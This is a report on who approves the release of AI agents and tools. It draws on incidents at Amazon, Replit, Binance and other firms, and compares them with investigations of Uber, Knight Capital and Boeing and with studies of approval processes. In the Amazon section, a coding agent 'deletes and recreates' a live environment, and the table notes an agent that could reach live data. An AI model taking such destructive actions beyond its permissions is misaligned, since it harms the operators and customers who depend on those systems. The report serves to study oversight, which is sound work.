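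Most release tests check whether a tool works for honest staff, and Binance's tool could have passed such a test. A reviewer also needs to ask what a stranger could do with the tool from a stolen account. Segal does not discuss who approved the tool or what access they allowed it, so readers cannot tell from his description whether anyone at Binance had asked this question.

*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. These steps close the route the attackers took, but they do not establish whether the company's other internal AI tools now have to pass a stricter check.

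### Amazon and the senior engineer's signature

Amazon has had a public dispute over whether an engineer's rank should determine who can release work done with AI. Other companies that deploy AI face the same question, though Amazon is not typical of them because it also builds AI models.

The dispute began with a December 2025 interruption to a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that it lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual work.

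Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This implies engineers could previously get at least some access to live systems without a colleague's review. Amazon may be right that the fault was not specific to AI, but an agent with the wrong permissions can do damage before anyone notices, and a second person might have spotted the error in the permissions.

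In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one of which lasted nearly six hours. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell called engineers to a meeting about them. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents". It reported that, according to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) described this requirement as one of several additional guardrails.

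Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Times paraphrases the sign-off rule instead of quoting it, and in at least one version of the article engineers "require" the sign-off, which could describe an existing rule. Amazon's denial is also narrower in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, where the company disputes only that these engineers now need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change.

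The same article reports that for 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical retail systems had to get extra approvals and document their changes more fully. If this applied to all critical changes, whether or not they were made with AI, Amazon could have made approval stricter and still truthfully denied having a new rule about AI tools.

There is a good argument for a rule like the reported one, whatever Amazon adopted. An experienced engineer is more likely to know that a wiki page is out of date, or that a small change will affect the checkout. Colleagues are also more likely to heed a senior person's objection, as several of Rakova's interviewees found. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers' experience.

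The main difficulty is finding time for reviews. Suppose two senior engineers review the work of ten colleagues, who each make three AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Splitting the 30 reviews takes each of them five hours a day. If one leaves, the other has ten hours of reviews a day and must either delay changes or read faster. If the remaining engineer has only two hours a day for reviews, each of the 30 changes gets four minutes, and approval is then weak evidence that the change is safe.

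Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that the sign-off rule adds to the workload of a much smaller team. Amazon disputes that the job cuts caused more outages, but having fewer experienced people would still mean longer waits for their approval.

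Seniority also does not make a reviewer independent, because a senior engineer who answers to the same sponsor as a junior one is working to the same launch date. The reported rule would not cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes, although a tired expert can accept bad advice too. It would also depend on engineers admitting that they had used AI, which they have a reason to hide if it means a two-day wait. Once AI has a part in nearly every change, the "AI-assisted" label would no longer separate risky changes from safe ones.

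The rule would probably work better if it depended on what a change could break, as it reportedly did in the 90-day measures. The critical systems included ordering and payments, and one of the March outages reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. A company could require an experienced reviewer from another team for changes to those systems, whoever wrote them, and let an ordinary colleague approve the rest, so that the few senior engineers have time to read the changes they approve.

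The table gives the answers for all six cases. "Not established" means that the evidence discussed here does not settle the point.

| Case | What was in use | Check before release | Who approved it | Objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Customer chatbot | Not established | Not established | A customer, afterwards | The airline said it would update the chatbot |
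| Replit, 2025 | Coding agent that could reach live data | Not established | Lemkin for his app; not established for the agent | A customer, afterwards | Separate databases, better recovery, planning mode |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Voice bot | An assessment of the jobs; not established for the bot | Not established | Staff and union, over the job cuts | The bank reversed the cuts |
| Amazon, 2025–26 | Coding agent and other AI tools | Apparently no compulsory peer review for some live access | Not established | Not established | Peer review; extra approvals on critical systems |
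| PocketOS, 2026 | Coding agent | Not established | Not established | Not established | The cloud provider delayed deletions |
| Binance, 2026 | Internal AI tool | Not established | Not established | Not established | Rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials |

### Which failures become public, and who describes them

These cases became public because somebody outside the company's control could see the failure or had a reason to publicise it. Moffatt brought a claim, and the tribunal published its reasons. Lemkin and Crane posted about their lost data, and the bank's staff had a union. Binance would have struggled to hide the loss of $6.3 billion. Shoppers noticed they could not pay, and journalists obtained Amazon's internal documents.

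Many failures have no such witness. If the retailer's refund agent pays 180 wrongful refunds a month, the customers who receive them will not complain, and the loss may show up only as a slightly worse month for store operations. Wrongly refused refunds would become known much sooner, so public incidents overrepresent some kinds of error and omit others.

Staff may also hide failures from their own employer. Segal points out that an employee who ran a malicious file during a fake job interview would have to admit to looking for another job to report it. He does not claim this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who make such reports. The same promise would help with agents, because an engineer who skipped a release check has a similar reason to stay quiet when the agent misbehaves.

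Surveys suggest that most failures stay private. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance. This may be because companies with better controls notice more problems, so a count of incidents could make a careful company look worse than a careless one.

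Disclosed incidents also leave out cases in which a reviewer stopped a dangerous agent, because there was nothing to disclose. Even if all six companies had lacked an independent reviewer, that would not show that reviewers prevent failures, because many companies without a public incident may also lack one.

The published accounts come largely from people with a stake in how the events are described. Amazon published corrections of the Financial Times in February and March 2026, and GeekWire called the February correction an unusually pointed public rebuttal. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a longtime observer of Amazon's cloud business, says the company moved from "informing" to "coping". But the newspaper did correct some of its initial assertions, as Amazon notes, so a story based on a leaked document can still be inaccurate.

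Roytburg reports, citing the Financial Times, that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing document before Amazon's meeting. The deletion could have been meant to hide the cause, or it could have corrected a draft that blamed AI for too much, which would fit Amazon's statement that only one incident involved an AI tool. Even with both versions, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing who made the change and why.

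Companies also tend not to identify who approved the system when they explain an incident. Amazon blamed a user and a misconfigured role, and Commonwealth Bank blamed an assessment. Brinsa similarly complains that the word "rogue" describes an alarming event without explaining how the software got the power to cause harm. Such explanations can be accurate but incomplete. Amazon's leaves out who configured the role and who decided that one person's mistake could reach a live system without a second check.

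A company could disclose how a release was approved in a few lines of its incident report, without exposing an employee to public blame. The report would give the approver's job title, the version the approver had seen, the tests it had passed, and any objections still open that day. Few companies are likely to volunteer this information while a customer or regulator might use it against them. An outside investigator with the power to demand approval records would not have to rely on voluntary disclosure.

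## What official investigations of other automated systems found about internal approval

Official investigators in the United States have described companies' internal decisions about releasing three other automated systems: Uber's self-driving test cars, Knight Capital's share-trading program, and the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Uber's test cars

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide mistakes from it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator, who was supposed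 to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. The agency also blamed poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division that built and tested the cars.

Two earlier decisions had left the car dependent on that one operator. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, which ATG set to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo made this possible, and both companies gave technical reasons for it. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

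ATG's own software did not fully replace the factory system that ATG had switched off. If an emergency called for hard braking, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to act. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not if it could only soften the impact. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British test centre reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy.

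The other decision came in September and October 2017, when ATG went from two operators per car to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. ATG told investigators that a new tablet had made this task simple enough for the driver to take on. It called the change an operational decision that allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

The NTSB attributes both decisions to ATG as a whole, not to a particular manager. It found that ATG had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations had those duties in addition to their own, without experience in safety management. If the operations department decided to use one operator, as ATG's description suggests, it was also responsible for reviewing the safety of its own decision. ATG did have a technical "System Safety" team,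 according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document from the investigation, but no separate department judged how ATG ran its tests.

An independent reviewer would have had evidence to examine. Supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras inside the cars, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crosswalks. ATG trained operators for this, but its software made no allowance for it. A reviewer who compared the training course with the software's design would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

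ATG stopped testing after the crash and resumed nine months later with two operators in each car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Its engineers had changed the frequency of their radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. A reviewer could have insisted on these changes from the start, though that might have delayed testing by months.

ATG also moved operational safety out of the operations department and into a new safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop, but someone else still decided whether to stop it. An internal audit recommended a formal process for approving and testing changes to the operators' tablet before they reached the whole fleet. ATG had used the tablet to justify removing the second operator, so the recommendation suggests that a change with major safety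 consequences had received only an informal review, or none.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main account of its internal decisions is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings and paid $12 million. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

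The SEC adopted that rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to the exchanges. A broker must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it looks erroneous or would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit. The broker must have direct and exclusive authority over these controls, so it cannot leave them to the customers who trade through it. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule therefore makes the chief executive answerable for the controls, but it does not specify who must approve new software.

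Knight's loss followed a series of decisions over nine years:

| When | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers | Knight; no role given |
| 2005 | Moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg | Knight; no role given |
| March 2012 | Certified the firm's controls, in the wrong words | The chief executive |
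| From July 27, 2012 | Copied a new program to seven of eight servers and missed the last | One technician |
| August 1, before trading opened | Did not act on 97 automatic emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled" | A group of Knight staff |
| August 1, after trading opened | Tried to repair the system while it was still trading | The technology team |

The new program reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old Power Peg code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept sending more. As a result, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. The technology team then removed the new program from the other seven servers, which gave them the same fault.

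No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check for this system, although other groups at the firm had written procedures. An auditor comparing what staff did with the firm's policy would have found nothing wrong. The SEC held that a written requirement for "a simple double-check" could have prevented the event.

Knight's compliance department wrote procedures for reviewing the firm's controls, and a separate supervisory control group carried out the reviews. Each procedure required a senior member of the business unit under review to approve the group's work. A compliance analyst also checked the work twice a year. None of the reviews considered whether the order system might malfunction or how staff installed new code, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to judge the controls or only to confirm that they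 existed. The gaps that the SEC describes look more like inattention than pressure from managers, but a reviewer whose report needs the business unit's approval has a reason not to look for expensive problems.

The chief executive's certification did not help either, because a signature makes an executive accountable without providing the information needed to exercise real authority. The rule required the chief executive to certify that Knight's controls complied, but the signed document stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar mistake.

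Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, how Knight released software. The consultant had to send its report to Knight and the SEC's staff at the same time, so Knight could not see it first and ask for changes. If Knight considered a recommendation impractical, it could propose in writing an alternative that would achieve the same aim. A company could use the same procedure to override its own reviewers, with a board committee in place of the SEC.

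### Boeing's in-house approvers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but delegates much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing employees can approve parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. The employees who do this have formal authority from the government but are paid by Boeing.

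The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed people including the former general manager and former chief project engineer of Boeing's MAX programme. In its final report, the committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, Boeing's management for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is a reason for some caution about its tone.

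According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that one of Boeing's approvers raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not make adequate design changes as a result. The approver had recorded a concern without blocking anything. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

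The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined the same certification and published its findings in 2021. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This kind of problem is harder to detect, because the FAA had the authority to refuse the design but lacked the information that Boeing had.

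The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's approval unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. In some cases, according to a passage of the audit quoted in World of Aviation, the same engineer "worked on a particular design and then approved the design". This problem is more basic than pressure from a manager, because engineers are poorly placed to find faults in their own work even when nobody pressures them.

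Boeing also faced allegations that it pressured staff. HSToday reports that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had set up its approval unit improperly and had put undue pressure on its members or interfered with them. The other included similar allegations about an aircraft inspection. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee about "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff and said that engineers with specialist knowledge had not been heard. When the committee published its report, the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on Boeing's approvers. Whistleblowers are not a representative sample of Boeing's staff, so their accounts cannot show how common the pressure was.

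The settlement was small compared with what Boeing stood to gain from selling aircraft. In 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 230 Boeing 737s, mostly the MAX, for $22 billion, or about $96 million each. The settlement was about 1.3% of the price of one plane. A 2020 law allows the FAA to impose larger penalties. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The two still listed as open don't concern the independence of Boeing's approvers.

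### How far the comparison holds for office agents

In all three companies, the people best placed to object depended on those who wanted to go ahead. Uber's safety manager ran the operations department, Knight's business units approved the work of the people who reviewed those units' controls, and Boeing paid its own approvers. Like the AI agent incidents, these cases show how a weak approval process can contribute to a failure. They don't show how much it raises the risk, because nobody investigated similar companies that had no disaster.

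A lighter check is reasonable for a retailer's refund agent than for an aircraft, because an aircraft failure can kill hundreds of people, while a refund agent's mistakes mostly lose money. This difference matters less for Knight, where the damage was also financial. Its software repeated one mistake millions of times while staff were still looking for the cause. An agent that issues refunds or changes records could do the same on a smaller scale.

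Aircraft makers also release products slowly, whereas a product manager can rewrite an agent's prompt in an afternoon. A slow release gives people more time to object, but that was not enough at Boeing, where an approver raised concerns two years before the first crash. A company that changes its agents every week cannot copy aircraft certification, but it could easily adopt the check that Knight lacked. A second person should need only a few minutes to confirm that eight servers run the same program.

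The presence of a regulator is the least consistent difference between these cases and companies that deploy agents. The FAA had to certify the 737 MAX, and an SEC rule covered Knight's controls. But Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car, and the federal guidance was voluntary, so Uber was in much the same position as most companies that deploy agents today. Boeing's approvers had a federal agency behind them, yet some still came under pressure, according to the FAA. A reviewer at a retailer has no such backing and might be more exposed, but the retailer's managers may have less reason to apply pressure, because no retailer has $22 billion at stake in one customer's order for a refund agent.

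One lesson that applies despite these differences is that removing a safeguard should count as a release. Uber had a reason for each of its two decisions, but together they left one distracted person to prevent a crash. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 180 wrongful refunds a month at $80 each. A clerk who confirms every refund stops 120 of them, and a later audit recovers half of the remaining 60, so the retailer loses $2,400. Customer service then asks to drop the clerk, and the finance department asks to drop the audit. If a reviewer judges each request on the assumption that the other safeguard will stay, dropping the clerk appears to cost $4,800 a month and dropping the audit $2,400, or $7,200 in total. Dropping both actually costs $12,000, because each estimate relied on the other safeguard to catch some of the wrongful refunds. The reviewer needs a list of all the safeguards still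 in place and the authority to refuse the second request even if the first was approved.

Knight's failure also shows that a reviewer should check what is running as well as what someone approved. A company may connect one agent to its website, its phone line and an internal chat program. If an update reaches only two of the three, people using the third will still get the old version, which may have access to tools that the update was supposed to remove. Someone other than the person who installed the update should confirm it.

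Another inexpensive safeguard is to decide in advance who may switch the agent off, and when. Knight's staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they had no guidance on when to disconnect the system and tried to repair it instead. The retailer could let any customer service supervisor suspend the refund agent, and have the software suspend it automatically if hourly refunds exceed three times the usual number. A false alarm would take up a few hours of staff time. The reviewer should decide when to restart the agent, because the sponsor would be under pressure to restart it before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

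A large safety department would be harder for a small company to copy. ATG, which had more than 1,000 employees, expected to need four or five years to complete its new safety management system. A company with 50 employees and one agent could not justify anything similar. It could still give the review to someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch, and have that person report to the chief executive instead of the sponsor. This would meet only part of what bank regulators mean by effective challenge, because the reviewer would also need to understand the agent. But it would avoid the arrangement at Knight, where reviewers needed the approval of the business they were reviewing.

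## What measured studies of approval in other fields suggest

Measuring the effect of independent approval requires comparing organisations that have it with similar ones that don't. No such study appears to exist for AI agents. Researchers would need data on many agents, including who could block each one and how many problems followed its release, and companies publish almost none of this.

Two recent papers address related questions. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an agent qualifies for a particular job. The method searches for the cheapest arrangement of human oversight that meets set limits on reliability and risk, then tests that arrangement on new cases. The retailer could use it to decide how many refunds a clerk should check, but someone would still have to set the limits. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) surveys 52 publicly reported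 incidents involving agents and language models and considers which checks might have prevented them. The survey does not compare these agents with ones that caused no incident.

Studies of software changes, banks and new drugs include comparisons that are missing from research on agents. They examine the approver's distance from the work, a reviewer's standing in the organisation, and the effect of a deadline. Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so the reliability of the findings depends heavily on how well the researchers ruled out other explanations.

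### Outside boards and software changes

In many companies, an engineer who wants to change a running system needs approval from a senior manager or from a change approval board, which is a committee outside the engineer's team. DORA, a research programme that surveys people who work on software, has tested whether requiring this approval helps by looking at how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often an organisation releases, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail.

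*Chapter 7*, a set of notes on the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which presents DORA's early research, compares four arrangements for approving changes. Organisations performed worse if an outside body approved every change. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant relationship with performance. Organisations that relied on review by colleagues did better, and so did those with no approval process. Outside approval was correlated with slower changes, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed.

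DORA (2019) also recommended moving away from heavy approval processes. DORA's guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, relies on that year's research and reports no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It favours peer review, in which a colleague approves each change during development, supported by automated tests and by monitoring that catches faults soon after release.

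DORA explains the result partly by the size of releases. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release many together. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a release of twenty changes has a 33% chance of including at least one bad one, and the engineers then have to find it among the twenty.

The same arithmetic makes the finding about failures harder to interpret. Suppose 15% of releases fail at each of two companies. One uses peer review and puts five changes in each release, which implies that about 3.2% of its changes are faulty. The other uses a board and puts 20 changes in each release, which implies about 0.8%. If people answering the survey counted a whole release as one change, the two companies would look equally safe, even though the second company's changes were faulty about a quarter as often.

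Riskier companies may also be more likely to set up boards. If a board cut a bank's failure rate from 30% to 15%, and a start-up with simpler systems had a rate of 15% without a board, a later survey would find no difference between them. DORA observes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding heavier approvals. It considers this a mistake, but it means that failures can lead to boards, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot rule this out. The finding about delay is more secure, because waiting for a committee takes time whatever the reason for having one.

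In *The New Change Management*, the research firm Forrester also found no correlation between sending every change to a board and failure rates, business results or availability (the share of time that systems are working). It did find a strong correlation between "effective change management" and availability, but that is weaker evidence if respondents rated their own procedures.

These studies apply best to small changes made after an AI agent launches, such as a rewritten sentence in the prompt. They give a company good reason not to send every such change to a monthly committee. But the alternative, peer review, depends on tests and monitoring, which work less well for agents because a wrongful refund may not show up within minutes the way a broken checkout page does. Peer reviewers also usually aren't independent of the sponsor, which matters when a launch is disputed.

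DORA leaves the board only those trade-offs between time to market and business risk that need higher-level approval. Whether to launch the refund agent after nine wrongful refunds in 1,000 tests is one such decision. The software research therefore applies mostly to later edits and gives little reason to keep the launch decision from someone senior. The result for high-risk changes also suggests that tiered review avoids much of the downside of sending everything to a board.

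### Risk officers with rank

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether American banks took fewer dangerous risks when their risk officers had more standing. They studied the parent companies of 72 listed banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 they built a yearly index with six parts:

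| Part of the index | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% |
| That officer ranks as an executive officer | 40.2% |
| That officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The officer's pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in finance | 30.7% |
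| The risk committee met more often than the average one | 43.9% |

A statistical technique weights the six parts so that the index captures as much as possible of what they have in common. Companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that a risk officer outside that group earned just less than the fifth executive. This assumption probably makes weak risk officers look stronger than they were, which should make any benefit harder to detect.

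Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. In their simplest estimate, a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce 4.7% to about 4.4%. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2%, to about 4.1%.

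The pattern also held during the financial crisis. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

Ellul and Yerramilli set out the rival hypothesis that banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while the trading desks keep the real power, which amounts to decoupling. If most banks did this, the index should have had no relation to risk.

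However, a cautious bank might both avoid risk and promote its risk officer, without the promotion reducing its risk. Comparing the same bank across years removes the effect of a lasting culture of caution, but it doesn't help if the bank became more cautious in a particular year and changed both things at once. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore needed something that strengthened a bank's risk function for reasons unrelated to the bank's appetite for risk.

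Banks generally strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. The study used how much other banks of similar size did so to help predict a given bank's score on the index of risk-function strength in later years. The part of the score predicted this way should not reflect the bank's own change of mind, and it was still associated with lower tail risk after 2000.

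This method fails if something else affected banks of similar size in the same years. A 1999 law that removed some limits on banks' activities may well have changed the risks of large banks more than those of small ones. The behaviour of other banks is also a fairly weak predictor in the yearly data, with an F-statistic of 9.24 where researchers usually want at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, and they think both explanations are partly true.

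They also tried to separate the risk officer's standing, measured by pay, from the quality of the board's oversight. Higher pay for the risk officer before the crisis was linked mainly to higher profits during it, while better board oversight before the crisis was linked to fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither measure on its own was significantly linked to tail risk. Promoting a risk officer may therefore achieve little unless someone on the board also understands the warnings.

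The equivalent in an agent's release gate would be a high-ranking reviewer who can appeal to a well-informed superior. But the index does not record whether a risk officer could block a transaction, or ever did. A reviewer's pay is also an ambiguous sign of standing if it includes launch bonuses. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Keys and colleagues of mortgage lending, which is closer to a release gate because the lender approves or refuses each loan. Lenders that gave the risk manager a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults on the mortgages they made.

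### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and ten months, originally twelve, for most others. The agency aims to meet the deadline for nine in ten applications and risks losing fees if it doesn't.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that approvals then began to cluster before the deadline. For priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

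In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved close to a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. Their first figures were 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too.

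The correction did not settle the dispute. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that extending the data through 2007 gave 20% compared with 9.7%. The FDA had said its own records showed no statistically significant difference. In KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready".

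The counts are small, so a few errors matter. The corrected figures are about 13 of 88 drugs (15%) and about 11 of 226 (5%). If five of the 13 were counted by mistake, the first share would drop to 9%, and chance could easily produce the gap between 9% and 5%.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had odds ratios of 3.27 for a later black-box warning and 6.92 for withdrawal on safety grounds. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, especially for withdrawals.

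The hardest applications may take longest to review and still be waiting when the deadline approaches, which could explain the link without haste. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. They also compared these drugs with others that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before it had deadlines, and the link remained. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reply that the analysis left out obvious factors and still contained clear errors. With corrected data and further adjustments, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he knew the subject well but was also defending his employer.

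Other researchers have since found a similar link. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on a study of 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had significantly more safety problems. Nearly half of the problems the study counted were safety notices, which can be less serious than a withdrawal. The link is probably real, but nobody has shown conclusively that haste causes it.

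Haste could do harm at the end of a review, when FDA staff finish the warnings on the label. Some staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them rush this step. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees about fewer drugs once it had deadlines. The researchers accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

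A company's fixed launch date resembles an FDA deadline, and the people interviewed about release decisions described similar pressure. The FDA's reviewers are experts, work outside the companies that gain from approval, and have a legal right to refuse. If a deadline affects even their decisions, the formal power to block a release will not protect a retailer's reviewer from deadline pressure. The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence, because a drug reviewer has months and clinical trial results, while an agent's reviewer may have a few days and 1,000 test conversations.

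The FDA also bears the consequences when it is late, but a company can set up its release checks differently. The reviewer has less reason to hurry if an unfinished review automatically delays the launch. If the agent instead goes live unless someone objects in time, the sponsor gains by sending the evidence late.

### When independent approval is likely to help

Outside approval of software changes brought no visible gain in safety, yet banks with stronger risk functions had smaller extreme losses. Both results make sense if an outsider's usefulness depends on knowledge and influence. DORA notes that approval board members far from a change may not understand its implications. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that such a board will mostly accept what the engineers propose, so it adds a delay and changes few decisions. A senior risk officer who follows the bank's business all year, and whose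 warnings reach an experienced director, has a better chance of finding a bad decision and getting it changed.

That explanation is plausible, but neither study measured what the reviewers knew. The studies also looked at different outcomes. The software surveys counted frequent failures, most of them presumably small, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked at rare, large losses. Outside reviewers might do little to prevent frequent failures but be valuable in preventing large losses, even if they were equally well informed about both.

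The value of a review depends on its speed as well as the reviewer's skill. The retailer gains $45,600 a month from its refund agent, so a delay costs it about $1,500 a day, or $10,600 a week. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden fault that would cost $100,000, and that a reviewer would find the fault half the time. The review is then worth $5,000 on average, before counting the delay. If it takes a day, the retailer comes out $3,500 ahead, but if an equally good reviewer takes a week, the retailer loses $5,600. A committee that takes a week and finds nothing costs the retailer the full $10,600.

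Large companies could measure the effect of independent review on their own agents. Every edit to a prompt would still go through peer review and automated tests, and a random half would also go to an independent reviewer. Staff who did not know which edits had received the extra review would then count how many caused harm. If the extra review cut the share of harmful edits from 10% to 5%, the company would need about 430 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 edits a week, that would take about ten months. Few companies launch enough new agents to run the same experiment on first releases, so several would have to pool their results.
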